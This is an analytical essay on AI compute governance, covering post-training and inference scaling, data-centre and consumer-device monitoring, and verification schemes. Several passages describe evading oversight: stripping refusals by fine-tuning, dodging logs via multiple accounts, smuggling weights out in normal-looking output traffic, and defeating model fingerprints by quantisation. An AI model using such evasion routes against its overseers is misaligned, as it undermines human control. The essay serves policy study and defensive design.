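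*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the programming-software company Cursor, reports that the company increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training took more compute than pre-training had. It does not give either amount, and post-training would exceed pre-training more easily if the base model was small. Still, a regime that measured only pre-training would have missed more than half of the compute used to train this model.

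Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes further pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5, with 25 times as many artificial training tasks as for the previous Composer. A company can therefore produce a much more capable model without doing the initial pre-training run that would be easiest to detect.

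### How much dangerous ability post-training adds

The clearest example is still GLM-5.3, which through post-training alone more than doubled its predecessor's score for developing attacks. But Z.ai is an established developer with a large research budget, so the result does not show how little training would have been enough or whether a small group could have matched it.

Reinforcement learning has improved harmless skills by different amounts in different models. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, went from solving about 55% of the hardest problems in a mathematics test to about 90%. Olmo 3 gained less, improving by 5–6 points on tests of complex reasoning over the previous training stage.

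Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers quickly. Hacking suits it too, because a program can test whether an attack on a practice system worked. Many claims in biology can only be checked in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive. Post-training is therefore a more immediate concern for cyber risk than for biological risk. Fine-tuning on specialist data could still add biological knowledge, though, because it needs no automatic check.

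Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mainly brings out existing ones. The subtitle of *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* calls it "sparse policy selection, not capability learning", while Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that it lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of computing per answer. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, testers could in principle find a dangerous skill in the base model by giving it enough attempts, but if it creates new ones, a base model could pass thorough tests and still become dangerous after further training.

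Removing a model's safeguards takes less compute than adding a skill, because the model already has the ability and only its refusals have to be trained away. AISI found that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, so a regime should judge an open-weight model by what it could do without refusals.

### Does reinforcement learning scale poorly?

If post-training needs enormous amounts of compute to make a model much more capable, inspectors have a good chance of catching the runs that matter. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has argued that it does. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show the model's score on a mathematics competition, one as training compute increases and the other as the model spends more compute on each answer:

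- A hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
- A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

The second slope is roughly half the first. Ord concludes that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times more compute per answer. (The approximate scores give about 4,000 times, but the charts do not support much precision.) Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning may give a model a single score after many thousands of tokens, whereas pre-training corrects it on every token.

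Ord accepts that reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first because, as *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* explains, it used little compute compared with pre-training. A developer that increases reinforcement learning from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord also thinks that most of the benefit comes from teaching models to make use of longer answers, which require more inference compute every time someone uses the model.

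Epoch AI agrees that longer answers account for much of the gain but doubts the rest of Ord's argument. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Methods have probably improved since, because developers had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was a small part of their costs. In one comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one, although at a much smaller scale than o1. More recently, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with hints at the exact points where an attempt went wrong, which provide more information than a single score at the end.

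Epoch AI also points out that the cost of a capability falls quickly after it first appears. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million tokens for the same result, at roughly a third of the cost.

Others are more confident still. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major recent gains to increases in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. A logarithmic relationship also means that each equal improvement takes several times more training time than the last, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They differ mainly over how steep this relationship is and how fast better methods make it steeper.

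Ord's argument applies best to broad improvements in the most capable models. If he is right, those improvements will need very large training runs, and much of the danger will depend on how much inference people can afford. His argument is less reassuring about narrow skills, such as the one Z.ai improved in GLM-5.3, because a malicious group may need only one such skill.

### Which post-training a regime could see

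A regime could realistically monitor post-training on the scale of Composer 1.5 or Grok 4. Such runs occupy many chips in data centres that a good register would already include. Inspectors there could re-run samples of the work or look for repeated deliveries of new weights, and would need to do so even at sites that say they only serve customers.

DeepSeek-R1 is closer to the limit. Its two main training runs used 512 chips, the first for about 198 hours and the second for about 80. By the estimate used earlier, a site with that many chips draws about 0.6 megawatts, and intelligence services might well overlook it. Inspectors could probably monitor a similar run if the chips were on a register, but they would have little chance of finding it from the outside.

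Compute monitoring can't catch small fine-tunes. The full recipe of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a model with about 7 billion parameters. That is roughly a day's work for one H100 at 40% utilisation, and about 275 times less than the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would begin to require approval for training. Someone could download an open-weight model and train it this way on an unregistered machine.

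A cloud provider would know who was renting its chips, but would learn little about the job from how the chips behaved. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions about insurance produces much the same power readings and network traffic as fine-tuning it to attack computers. The two jobs differ in their data and in how the model's outputs are scored. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service and keeps the weights itself can examine both before it agrees to run the job, but nobody is in a position to do so once the weights are public.

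## When inference in data centres needs monitoring

Checks on training can stop people from making a dangerous model, but they cannot control what people do with models that already exist. A regime might have to monitor inference as well, for any of three reasons:

- Users may misuse a dangerous model that is already available.
- An operator may spend so much compute on each answer that a model trained below a legal threshold performs like one trained above it.
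- Models may do AI research that leads to stronger models, even if nobody exceeds a limit on training.

These activities involve very different amounts of inference, so they call for different checks.

### Misuse can take very little compute

In 2026, the models with the strongest hacking skills ran in data centres, where their developers could still decide who used them. The amount of compute a customer used would be a poor guide to misuse. In the earlier example, one H100 took about a third of a second to produce a 1,000-token answer from a model with 70 billion parameters. Using 10,000 times as much compute on one hard question would take that chip only about an hour, or five hours at the slower speed typical of text generation. A company giving a million such answers a day would need at least 41,000 chips.

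In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) draws a similar distinction for stolen weights. A thief who wants to run a rival service saves little by stealing a model if most of the cost is in running it. A group that wants information about chemical or biological weapons may need good results on only a few tasks. Inference scaling increases the number of models capable enough for that group.

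### How inference scaling weakens training thresholds

A training threshold is useful only if training compute gives a rough idea of what a model can do. Inference scaling weakens that link, because a user can have the model reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Research cited by Ord suggests that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turns this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

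Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and a user runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. To match a model trained at the EU threshold, the user would need about 27 times the usual inference compute, or between 10 and 100 times across the range of estimates.

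The formula stops working once extra inference no longer helps. Many techniques plateau after inference grows by a few orders of magnitude, and Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times more. But developers have been raising these plateaus. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so it could raise a model to a higher tier in hacking without doing the same for its knowledge of biology.

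In a February 2025 essay, Ord presented inference scaling as a threat to the whole threshold approach. By October, however, Ord thought that governments need not abandon thresholds, because models trained with the most compute can also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. This argument supports rules aimed at the most capable models more than rules aimed at a particular skill, which a smaller model might reach with enough inference.

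One possible fix is a two-tier threshold. The rule would cover every model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, that had been post-trained to use large amounts of inference. Ord acknowledges that this would make the rule more complicated and the threshold less clear. The rule could also cover many more models, since dozens had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and reasoning training has since become common.

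The two-tier rule would still apply to the model itself. If regulators added each user's inference to the training total instead, the same model could be legal for one customer and illegal for another. Ord points out that thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, and that regulating dangerous uses is a different and harder task.

Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by testing models before release with as much inference as a determined user could afford. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Testing this way would let regulators learn what a model can do without monitoring anyone's use, but they would have to repeat the tests when someone found a better way to use extra inference.

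### Inference that feeds back into training

Inference has different consequences depending on whether it serves customers or the developer's own training. When customers pay for longer answers, the extra ability lasts only as long as somebody pays for it, and outsiders can see what the model does. When a developer trains a new model on those answers, some of the extra ability becomes part of the weights. Ord describes a cycle that could repeat many times:

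1. The developer gives a model a large amount of inference, so that it produces better results than usual.
2. The developer trains a new model to produce results of that quality without the extra inference.
3. The new model takes the place of the old one, and the cycle begins again.

Google DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In each round, the model searched through thousands of possible moves to find better ones than it could choose without searching, and was then trained to choose those better moves directly. Within 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, its rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, the final model had a rating of 3,055, the level of a professional.

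Unlike most useful work, Go has clear rules and an undisputed winner. Ord noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the full cycle successfully with language models. The cycle might plateau quickly or need a larger model in each round. But developers already use one model's output to train another, so inspectors could not treat a data centre as harmless just because it ran only inference.

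Inspectors would have to find out where the outputs went. If text is used to train a model, the compute that generated it should count towards that model's training compute, and Ord thinks it already does under the EU's AI Act. But the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the European market, so a company could make its best internal model much more capable before anyone outside knew. Ord therefore sees great value in requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

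### AI research done by models

Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft treaty that training was the main danger. As of August 2025, they judged, it was not obvious that inference with existing models could bring superintelligence substantially closer. But they accepted that inference would need controls if a model could automate much of AI development, because such a model could find algorithms that made up for the limits on hardware.

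The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then in about two years a run of that size will produce a model that would take 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. If AI researchers raised the rate of improvement to ninefold a year, this would take about one year.

The draft tries to prevent this by banning research that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think the ban is verifiable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments can interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Capable research models would weaken that check, because a state could replace most of a secret project's staff with copies of a model, leaving far fewer people who might reveal it.

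A government negotiating a treaty now could not safely assume that MIRI's judgement of August 2025, already more than a year old, will still hold when the treaty takes effect. MIRI's researchers warned that monitoring would become harder the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement. When they wrote, some large technology companies already said that AI produced a substantial fraction of their code. That alone does not show that models were speeding up AI research, because writing code is only part of it. But Scher and colleagues also cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and a treaty could easily take that long to negotiate and bring into force.

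Monitoring for this purpose could start with the leading developers' data centres. Monitoring training would also help indirectly, because researchers normally have to test a new algorithm by training a model with it. The MIRI draft allows only approved techniques in training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research. This check would miss experiments below 10²² FLOP.

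### Why the purpose of inference is hard to verify

Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Training leaves physical signs, such as heavy traffic between groups of chips. But a chip running an existing model does much the same calculations whether the model is helping a user design a cyberattack or write a novel.

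In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give several reasons why deployment is harder to regulate than development. People use models in many settings, and whether a use is acceptable may depend on the setting. A security tester and a criminal could ask a model to find flaws in the same program and receive identical answers. Inspectors who read both conversations would still need to know whether the program's owner had given permission.

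They also emphasise that a small amount of use may be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large proportion of all use. Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations, 100 of which contribute to an attack. Inspectors choosing conversations at random would have to read about 30 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognised it. Large-scale AI research would be easier to find this way. If it accounted for a tenth of a site's conversations, 29 random checks would give the same chance.

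Reading that much material would be a serious intrusion. Conversations with a model can contain medical details, company secrets or military plans. Harack and colleagues expect that monitoring how AI is used will require far more private information than monitoring how it is developed.

Monitoring of inference also has to be nearly complete. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so missing a few matters little, but a single unmonitored copy of a dangerous model can be enough to cause harm. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a regime would have to know of and monitor every copy in use.

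### What providers can already see

Companies that run models for customers already have many of the tools a domestic regime would need. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail, and Amazon's more briefly. All four companies count the tokens in each request, link requests to an account, limit how fast customers can send them and filter harmful content. Anthropic's published misuse procedure begins with slowing a customer's access and can end with terminating it.

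Some of these records are directly relevant to inference scaling. Providers count the tokens a model uses to reason separately from those in the final answer. With these counts, a regulator could find customers who use far more compute on each task than safety testers assumed, without reading what the customers wrote.

The protection has gaps. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but some customers can arrange for it to retain no data, so an investigator who arrived later would find no logs. A user can also spread a suspicious project over many accounts. Companies' monitoring may catch obvious attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that it is comprehensive and think it could become less reliable as models improve.

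Checking customers' identities would make it harder to use many accounts. Researchers have proposed that cloud providers verify their customers much as banks do. Ansari notes that such rules suit training better than inference. A large training run is a long job for one identifiable customer, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Providers' existing account checks are also less thorough than banks' full identity checks.

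When a customer rents chips and runs a downloaded model on them, the provider knows who is paying and how much compute they use, but the safeguards on its own models do not apply. Regulators would have to require the provider to check which model the customer is running.

### Lists of approved models

Harack and colleagues propose that monitored data centres identify each model by a fingerprint. Inspectors could then confirm that the model in use was the one testers had examined. A stricter rule could ban unknown models from those data centres.

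A list of approved model fingerprints could partly make up for the difficulty of catching small fine-tunes, because a modified model would not match the list if anyone tried to run it in a monitored data centre. Inspectors could notice the mismatch without reading any conversations.

The burden would fall largely on people who modify open-weight models for harmless reasons. For example, a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own terminology would need a new approval. Harack and colleagues concede that a strict ban on unknown models may be impractical while so many people use open ones. An approved list also controls only which models run, so it would not stop someone from misusing an approved model or using it for forbidden research.

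### Keeping weights inside watched sites

If a developer has not released a dangerous model, a regime could try to confine the weights to a few data centres and monitor those closely. Scher and Thiergart warn that this may be the only chance to monitor inference on the model. The security would have to withstand insiders as well as hackers, and a rival government would have to be able to verify it. Protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years, so Scher and Thiergart recommend starting early.

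Inspectors would need to control everything that could carry data out of the building. Harack and colleagues call this a digital perimeter. In one version, equipment at the boundary encrypts all outgoing files with two keys, one held by each government, so that neither can read a copied file without the other's help. An operator could still hide data inside outputs that look normal.

The larger the site, the faster its operator could smuggle out model weights in its output. Suppose 10,000 chips each send out 10,000 tokens a second, the upper estimate used earlier for DeepSeek-R1. At 2 bytes per token, the site sends out 200 megabytes a second. An operator that hid weights in 1% of this traffic could move a terabyte, about the size of the largest open models, in less than six days. With a group of 72 chips, it would take more than two years. Inspectors could therefore improve security by putting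 a separate boundary around each small group, though this would mean more equipment to install and check.

### A verification scheme for rival states

A provider's own records are of little use to a foreign government that suspects the provider's state of cheating. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that would let an operator prove it had followed the rules without showing its data to the other side. Both sides would first inspect the hardware in the operator's data centre, then keep watching for signs of tampering. As with the network taps described earlier, equipment in the data centre would produce short codes that commit the operator to its data. A secure facility would later check the data against these codes.

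Cankaya would put that facility inside the operator's own data centre. Harack and colleagues prefer a separate data centre in neutral territory, which both sides would help to build and secure. The operator would send its data there encrypted, and the other side could keep the content of its tests secret. The neutral data centre would delete the data once both sides had the results.

The codes could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new equipment in the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new chip features would take years to spread. They consider rules about computation in data centres unverifiable today but expect them to become verifiable with about five years of serious effort.

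The operator would declare in advance which model it would run, on which hardware and for what kinds of request. Automated tests, possibly including other AI models, would compare records of the inference with the declaration. Inspectors could run quick tests while the model was answering, or store the records and examine them afterwards. Delayed checks can be more thorough and protect the tests better, but by then a user may already have the information needed for an attack.

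The scheme is hard to apply to models that use outside tools. A model that browses the internet exchanges data with machines that nobody has inspected, and Harack and colleagues suspect that this problem may have no solution. Many AI agents use such tools, including the agents most useful for research, so a strict version of the scheme would rule out much ordinary use.

### When the operator is the adversary

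Ansari offers the broadest assessment of how well these tools would work, covering 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, but the technology may not be ready for enforcing a law. For example, several companies publish the results of safety evaluations, but none gives outsiders cryptographic proof that the results are genuine.

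The study also rates each mechanism against adversaries with different roles and resources. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms the study rates as adequate.

| Adversary's resources | Adequate against a user | Adequate against the model's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Most of the tools depend on an honest operator. A state that runs a model on its own machines can switch off the filters, falsify the logs and ignore the limits on use. Only three tools offer even partial protection against such a state: running the model in secure hardware that can prove which software it is using, adding digital signatures to an agent's actions, and limiting the rate of requests. Rate limits help only if the state still needs a commercial platform to reach a large scale.

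All the ratings are the judgements of one researcher, Ansari. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the 20 mechanisms were, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. The second person did not check the ratings against adversaries. Even so, the finding about state operators does not depend on small differences in the ratings, because it follows from the operator's control of the machines.

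Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of training models to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for models like those of 2024, but that it could be very hard for more capable ones. An operator with the weights could remove this refusal by fine-tuning, so inspectors would still have to confirm which model was running.

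If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch them off and lets inspectors keep checking that they are off. Scher and colleagues wrote this clause mainly with forbidden training in mind. If states later banned some kinds of inference too, the clause could force data centres that serve ordinary customers to shut down until someone developed a reliable way to check them.

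## When inference on small models needs monitoring

Inspectors can shut down a data centre because they know where it is and who runs it, but they usually don't know either of those things about a model on somebody's laptop. Scher and Thiergart note briefly in their appendix that people can already run small models on personal laptops, so a regime might have to monitor that kind of hardware too if a small model ever posed a catastrophic risk. In their best case, inspectors would need to monitor only the world's 50 largest data centres, but Scher and Thiergart think a regime will more likely have to monitor much more compute than that, especially as time passes.

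### Four conditions that must hold together

A government that monitored personal computers would intrude on almost everyone in order to catch a few people. It could justify this only if four conditions held at once:

- The dangerous model runs on hardware that ordinary people own. If it needs a cluster of AI chips, a chip register can cover it.
- A small amount of inference is enough to cause grave harm. If an attacker needs many millions of answers, one laptop is too slow, and a large group of machines is easier to find.
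- The weights are beyond recall. If only the developer has them, guarding them is simpler than monitoring everybody else.
- Cheaper defences fail. If a software update or a check on laboratory orders stops the attack, the government has no need to know who ran the model.

The conditions may hold for one danger but not another. They can also start to hold without a new model release, for example when someone finds a way to run an existing model on a smaller machine.

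### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in memory. The space they take up depends on how many there are and how precisely the computer stores each one:

Memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 or 8 bits each. Anyone can then round them to 4 bits, a step called quantisation, usually with a small loss of accuracy. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

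| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | One gaming graphics card with 32 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | Two such cards, or one H100 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | Twelve such cards, or five H100s |

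The computer also needs memory for the text the model is processing, so a model that barely fits in memory may be unable to handle long documents.

Memory also limits how fast a model can generate text. A computer serving one user has to read the model's active weights from memory for every token. The M4 Pro chip in some Apple laptops can read about 273 GB a second, which allows at most 68 tokens a second from a 4 GB model. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) gives similar speeds of 30–80 tokens a second for recent consumer chips.

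A laptop generating 50 tokens a second produces about 4.3 million tokens a day. In just over two days, it could use 10,000 times as much compute on one hard question as a 1,000-token answer normally takes. Inference scaling is therefore possible on a laptop, although a small model may stop improving long before it has used that much compute.

### Strong models on clusters too small to monitor

Under the MIRI draft, people may keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. That limit works well against large training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the assumptions they use for other runs, 16 H100s would need about eight years to do that much computation.

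Running the finished model is far easier. The 16 chips have 1,280 GB of memory in total, and DeepSeek-R1 takes 671 GB at one byte per parameter, which leaves 609 GB for users' text. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At 8% of their peak speed, as in the earlier example of text generation, the chips could produce about 1.4 billion tokens a day, or 1.4 million answers of 1,000 tokens. Even the largest open models, at about a terabyte, would fit on the cluster.

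A limit that makes large training runs impractical can therefore leave people free to run strong models. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want existing AI to stay in use. To stop people from running such models, a regime would have to lower the limit to four H100s, since five can hold DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits. It would also have to cover gaming hardware, because twelve Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards would hold the same model and cost less than $30,000 at the 2025 price, not counting the machines around them. To rule out the eight-billion-parameter model, the regime would have to restrict any device with 4 GB of memory, which includes most phones.

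### How quickly capabilities reach consumer hardware

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% in July 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December.

Much smaller models scored nearly as well. An eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 61% on the same questions in May 2025, one point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored seven months earlier. GPT-4, with an estimated 220 times as many parameters as the distilled model, scored 31% in June 2023.

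Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old. If it still held, models that run on a gaming card would match the general ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between October 2026 and April 2027. They might take longer to match its hacking skill, because open-weight models are further behind in hacking than on general tests.

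Researchers disagree about whether small models will keep catching up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will, because each increase in training compute improves a model by less than the one before. On their account, even a company that expands its training exponentially faster than its rivals will eventually have little advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the evidence as sparse and mixed, and finds that the answer depends on how much one values different levels of capability.

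Designers of a monitoring regime can partly avoid this dispute. If they are worried about a particular kind of attack, they need to know when small models will become good enough to help with it. How far small models then lag behind the best models matters less, except where defenders can use the better models to protect themselves.

### What small models still do badly

Small models do best on well-defined tasks. *Beyond Scaling* reports that WideSeek-R1-4B, with four billion parameters, performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 on structured tests of using tools and finding information. A substantial gap remained in open-ended scientific reasoning, programming from incomplete instructions, and tasks that require deep knowledge of the world.

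*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes a similar weakness in open models generally. It estimates that they lag by six months to a year and finds them less useful in practice for theoretical work. Benchmark scores may therefore give early warning of what small models will be able to do, but exaggerate how much they can already help with an unfamiliar scientific problem.

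A small model can make up for some of its missing knowledge by searching the internet. Its owner loses some of the secrecy of running it at home, because the search company and the websites it visits may keep records. Someone who downloads the relevant papers beforehand can avoid creating those records during the work.

### Open-weight models in cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026 that criminals and other attackers were using AI more. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes several incidents since September in which attackers broke into organisations' systems and disrupted their operations. The incidents involved autonomous penetration-testing tools, which defenders normally use to find weaknesses in their own systems. Some of these tools, including Artex and Cairn, are free to download.

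The attacks did not need new software flaws. The tools typically looked for publicly accessible systems and tried lists of weak passwords, so they found within minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC considers basic security practices even more important than before. These attacks therefore do not meet the condition that cheaper defences fail, although many organisations have yet to adopt those defences.

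It is also unclear how many of the attackers ran a model on their own hardware. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, they used either cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to AI services. Monitoring laptops would not help against attackers who used resellers, because commercial services run in data centres, where their providers could detect misuse.

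States use open models too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have adapted and retrained open models for intelligence work. Britain could not expect to reach those hackers by monitoring the devices sold in its shops.

Tests by Anthropic give a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

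In another test, the researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack, which took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40. Monitoring for large amounts of inference would therefore offer little protection against this kind of misuse. The cost is based on the prices of Z.ai's own online service, and the test does not show that the model would run on a laptop.

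### Small models and biological weapons

Evidence about biological risk comes mainly from tests of large closed models. In the safety documentation for Deep Research, a tool released in early 2025, OpenAI judged that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats (cited in Toner, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). By Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, models with similar scores on general benchmarks would have fitted on a gaming graphics card within about a year.

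Scores on general tests are a poor guide to biological danger, because biological work depends on deep knowledge that small models lack. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may also not learn for days or weeks that a step was wrong, so a model that gives confident but mistaken advice is much less useful to them than to a hacker, who can usually check it quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that besides advice, would-be attackers need materials, access to specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. A small model might remove one obstacle and leave the others in place. If it did become good enough, an attacker might need only a few hundred answers, and no limit on the amount of inference could prevent that.

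### What monitoring personal devices would involve

A regime could begin by registering consumer chips, but it would first have to decide which ones to include. Scher and Thiergart define AI chips by the criteria in American export controls, but expect that future advances could make other hardware useful for AI. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement might have to cover them or require manufacturers to limit their use for AI. Leaving out weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to carry out, but would leave a significant share of AI work unregulated, at least at first.

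Registration would help most against people who combine many gaming cards for training. Cryptocurrency miners have pooled computers this way, and Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably detect a large effort to do the same for AI. Someone who runs a downloaded model on one card has no partners who might report them, and the register would list them among millions of people who bought the card to play games.

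To learn what a device is doing, a government would need controls in its hardware or software. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers are a precedent. They must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. A receiver can measure its own speed, but a chip has no comparable way to recognise a dangerous request. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that enforce rules about a model's behaviour, and expect the necessary tests to slow the device. The tests would also be on the device, where its owner could study them and find a way around them.

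Manufacturers could instead build chips that run only licensed models. Reliable licensing systems for chips do not yet exist, and replacing the devices people already own would take years. Anyone who writes a model or adapts an open one would need permission to run it on their own computer.

Software controls would be quicker to introduce. An operating system might search a computer's files for the fingerprints of forbidden models. But rounding or slightly retraining the weights changes an exact fingerprint, and a looser match would raise more false alarms. Users can also install an operating system without the check, or keep an old computer offline.

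False alarms would be a serious problem even with very accurate software. If a government monitored a billion devices and each raised one false alarm every ten years, investigators would receive about 270,000 a day. They would have to search people's computers to find out which alarms were real.

Monitoring local inference would also intrude heavily on privacy. People often run models locally because they do not want to send medical, legal or business documents to a company. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs. The tools that commercial providers use would not help, because requests to a model on a personal computer do not pass through them.

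Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe privacy rights, but think the risks from dangerous AI will outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring in most cases. That argument is persuasive only if monitoring would prevent much of the harm. The people with the strongest reasons to avoid the checks would also try hardest to avoid them, and a single old graphics card might be all they need.

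### Lessons from weapons and other mobile devices

Harack and colleagues outline how states might verify rules for AI on mobile devices, using weapons as their main example. They rate verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and as still limited after five years of serious effort, though they expect that much effort to be enough for data centres.

Inspectors could examine a weapon to confirm that its AI cannot fire it, or that the weapon lacks the computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. But a state would be reluctant to allow this, since a rival could use almost any detail of the design to develop countermeasures. Inspectors could also check which model the weapon contained, but its owner could replace the model in a software update after they left.

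Consumer devices are easier to monitor in that their designs are less secret, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably left out methods that would be reasonable for civilian devices. But monitoring is also harder because people own billions of phones and laptops, update them constantly and use them for almost everything. Checking memory or computing power would not help, because any recent laptop has enough of both to run a small model.

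### Preventing release, tracking sales and guarding physical steps

A small model is easiest to control before its developer publishes the weights, because control then depends on one company's decision rather than on monitoring millions of people. Before publishing, the company should test the model with its refusals removed and with plenty of inference compute, and check whether others could use it to train a smaller model with the same dangerous skill.

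Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could stop a capability from spreading for long. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that tried would need to license new models, restrict open ones and perhaps control who may use commercial services. They also call this approach brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. Their objection is weaker against a short delay, which they agree could give defenders time to prepare.

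Tracking chip sales can make it harder to assemble a cluster for DeepSeek-R1 or a larger model, but it does little about models that need only one graphics processor. Toner thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit who can build the enormous clusters that frontier training requires.

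Governments can guard the physical steps of making biological weapons. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers' identities. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps in the checks. These measures work whether an attacker got advice from a laptop, a commercial service or a textbook, and they affect far fewer people than a search of every computer. However, they depend on wide coverage, because an attacker can look for a supplier that does not check.

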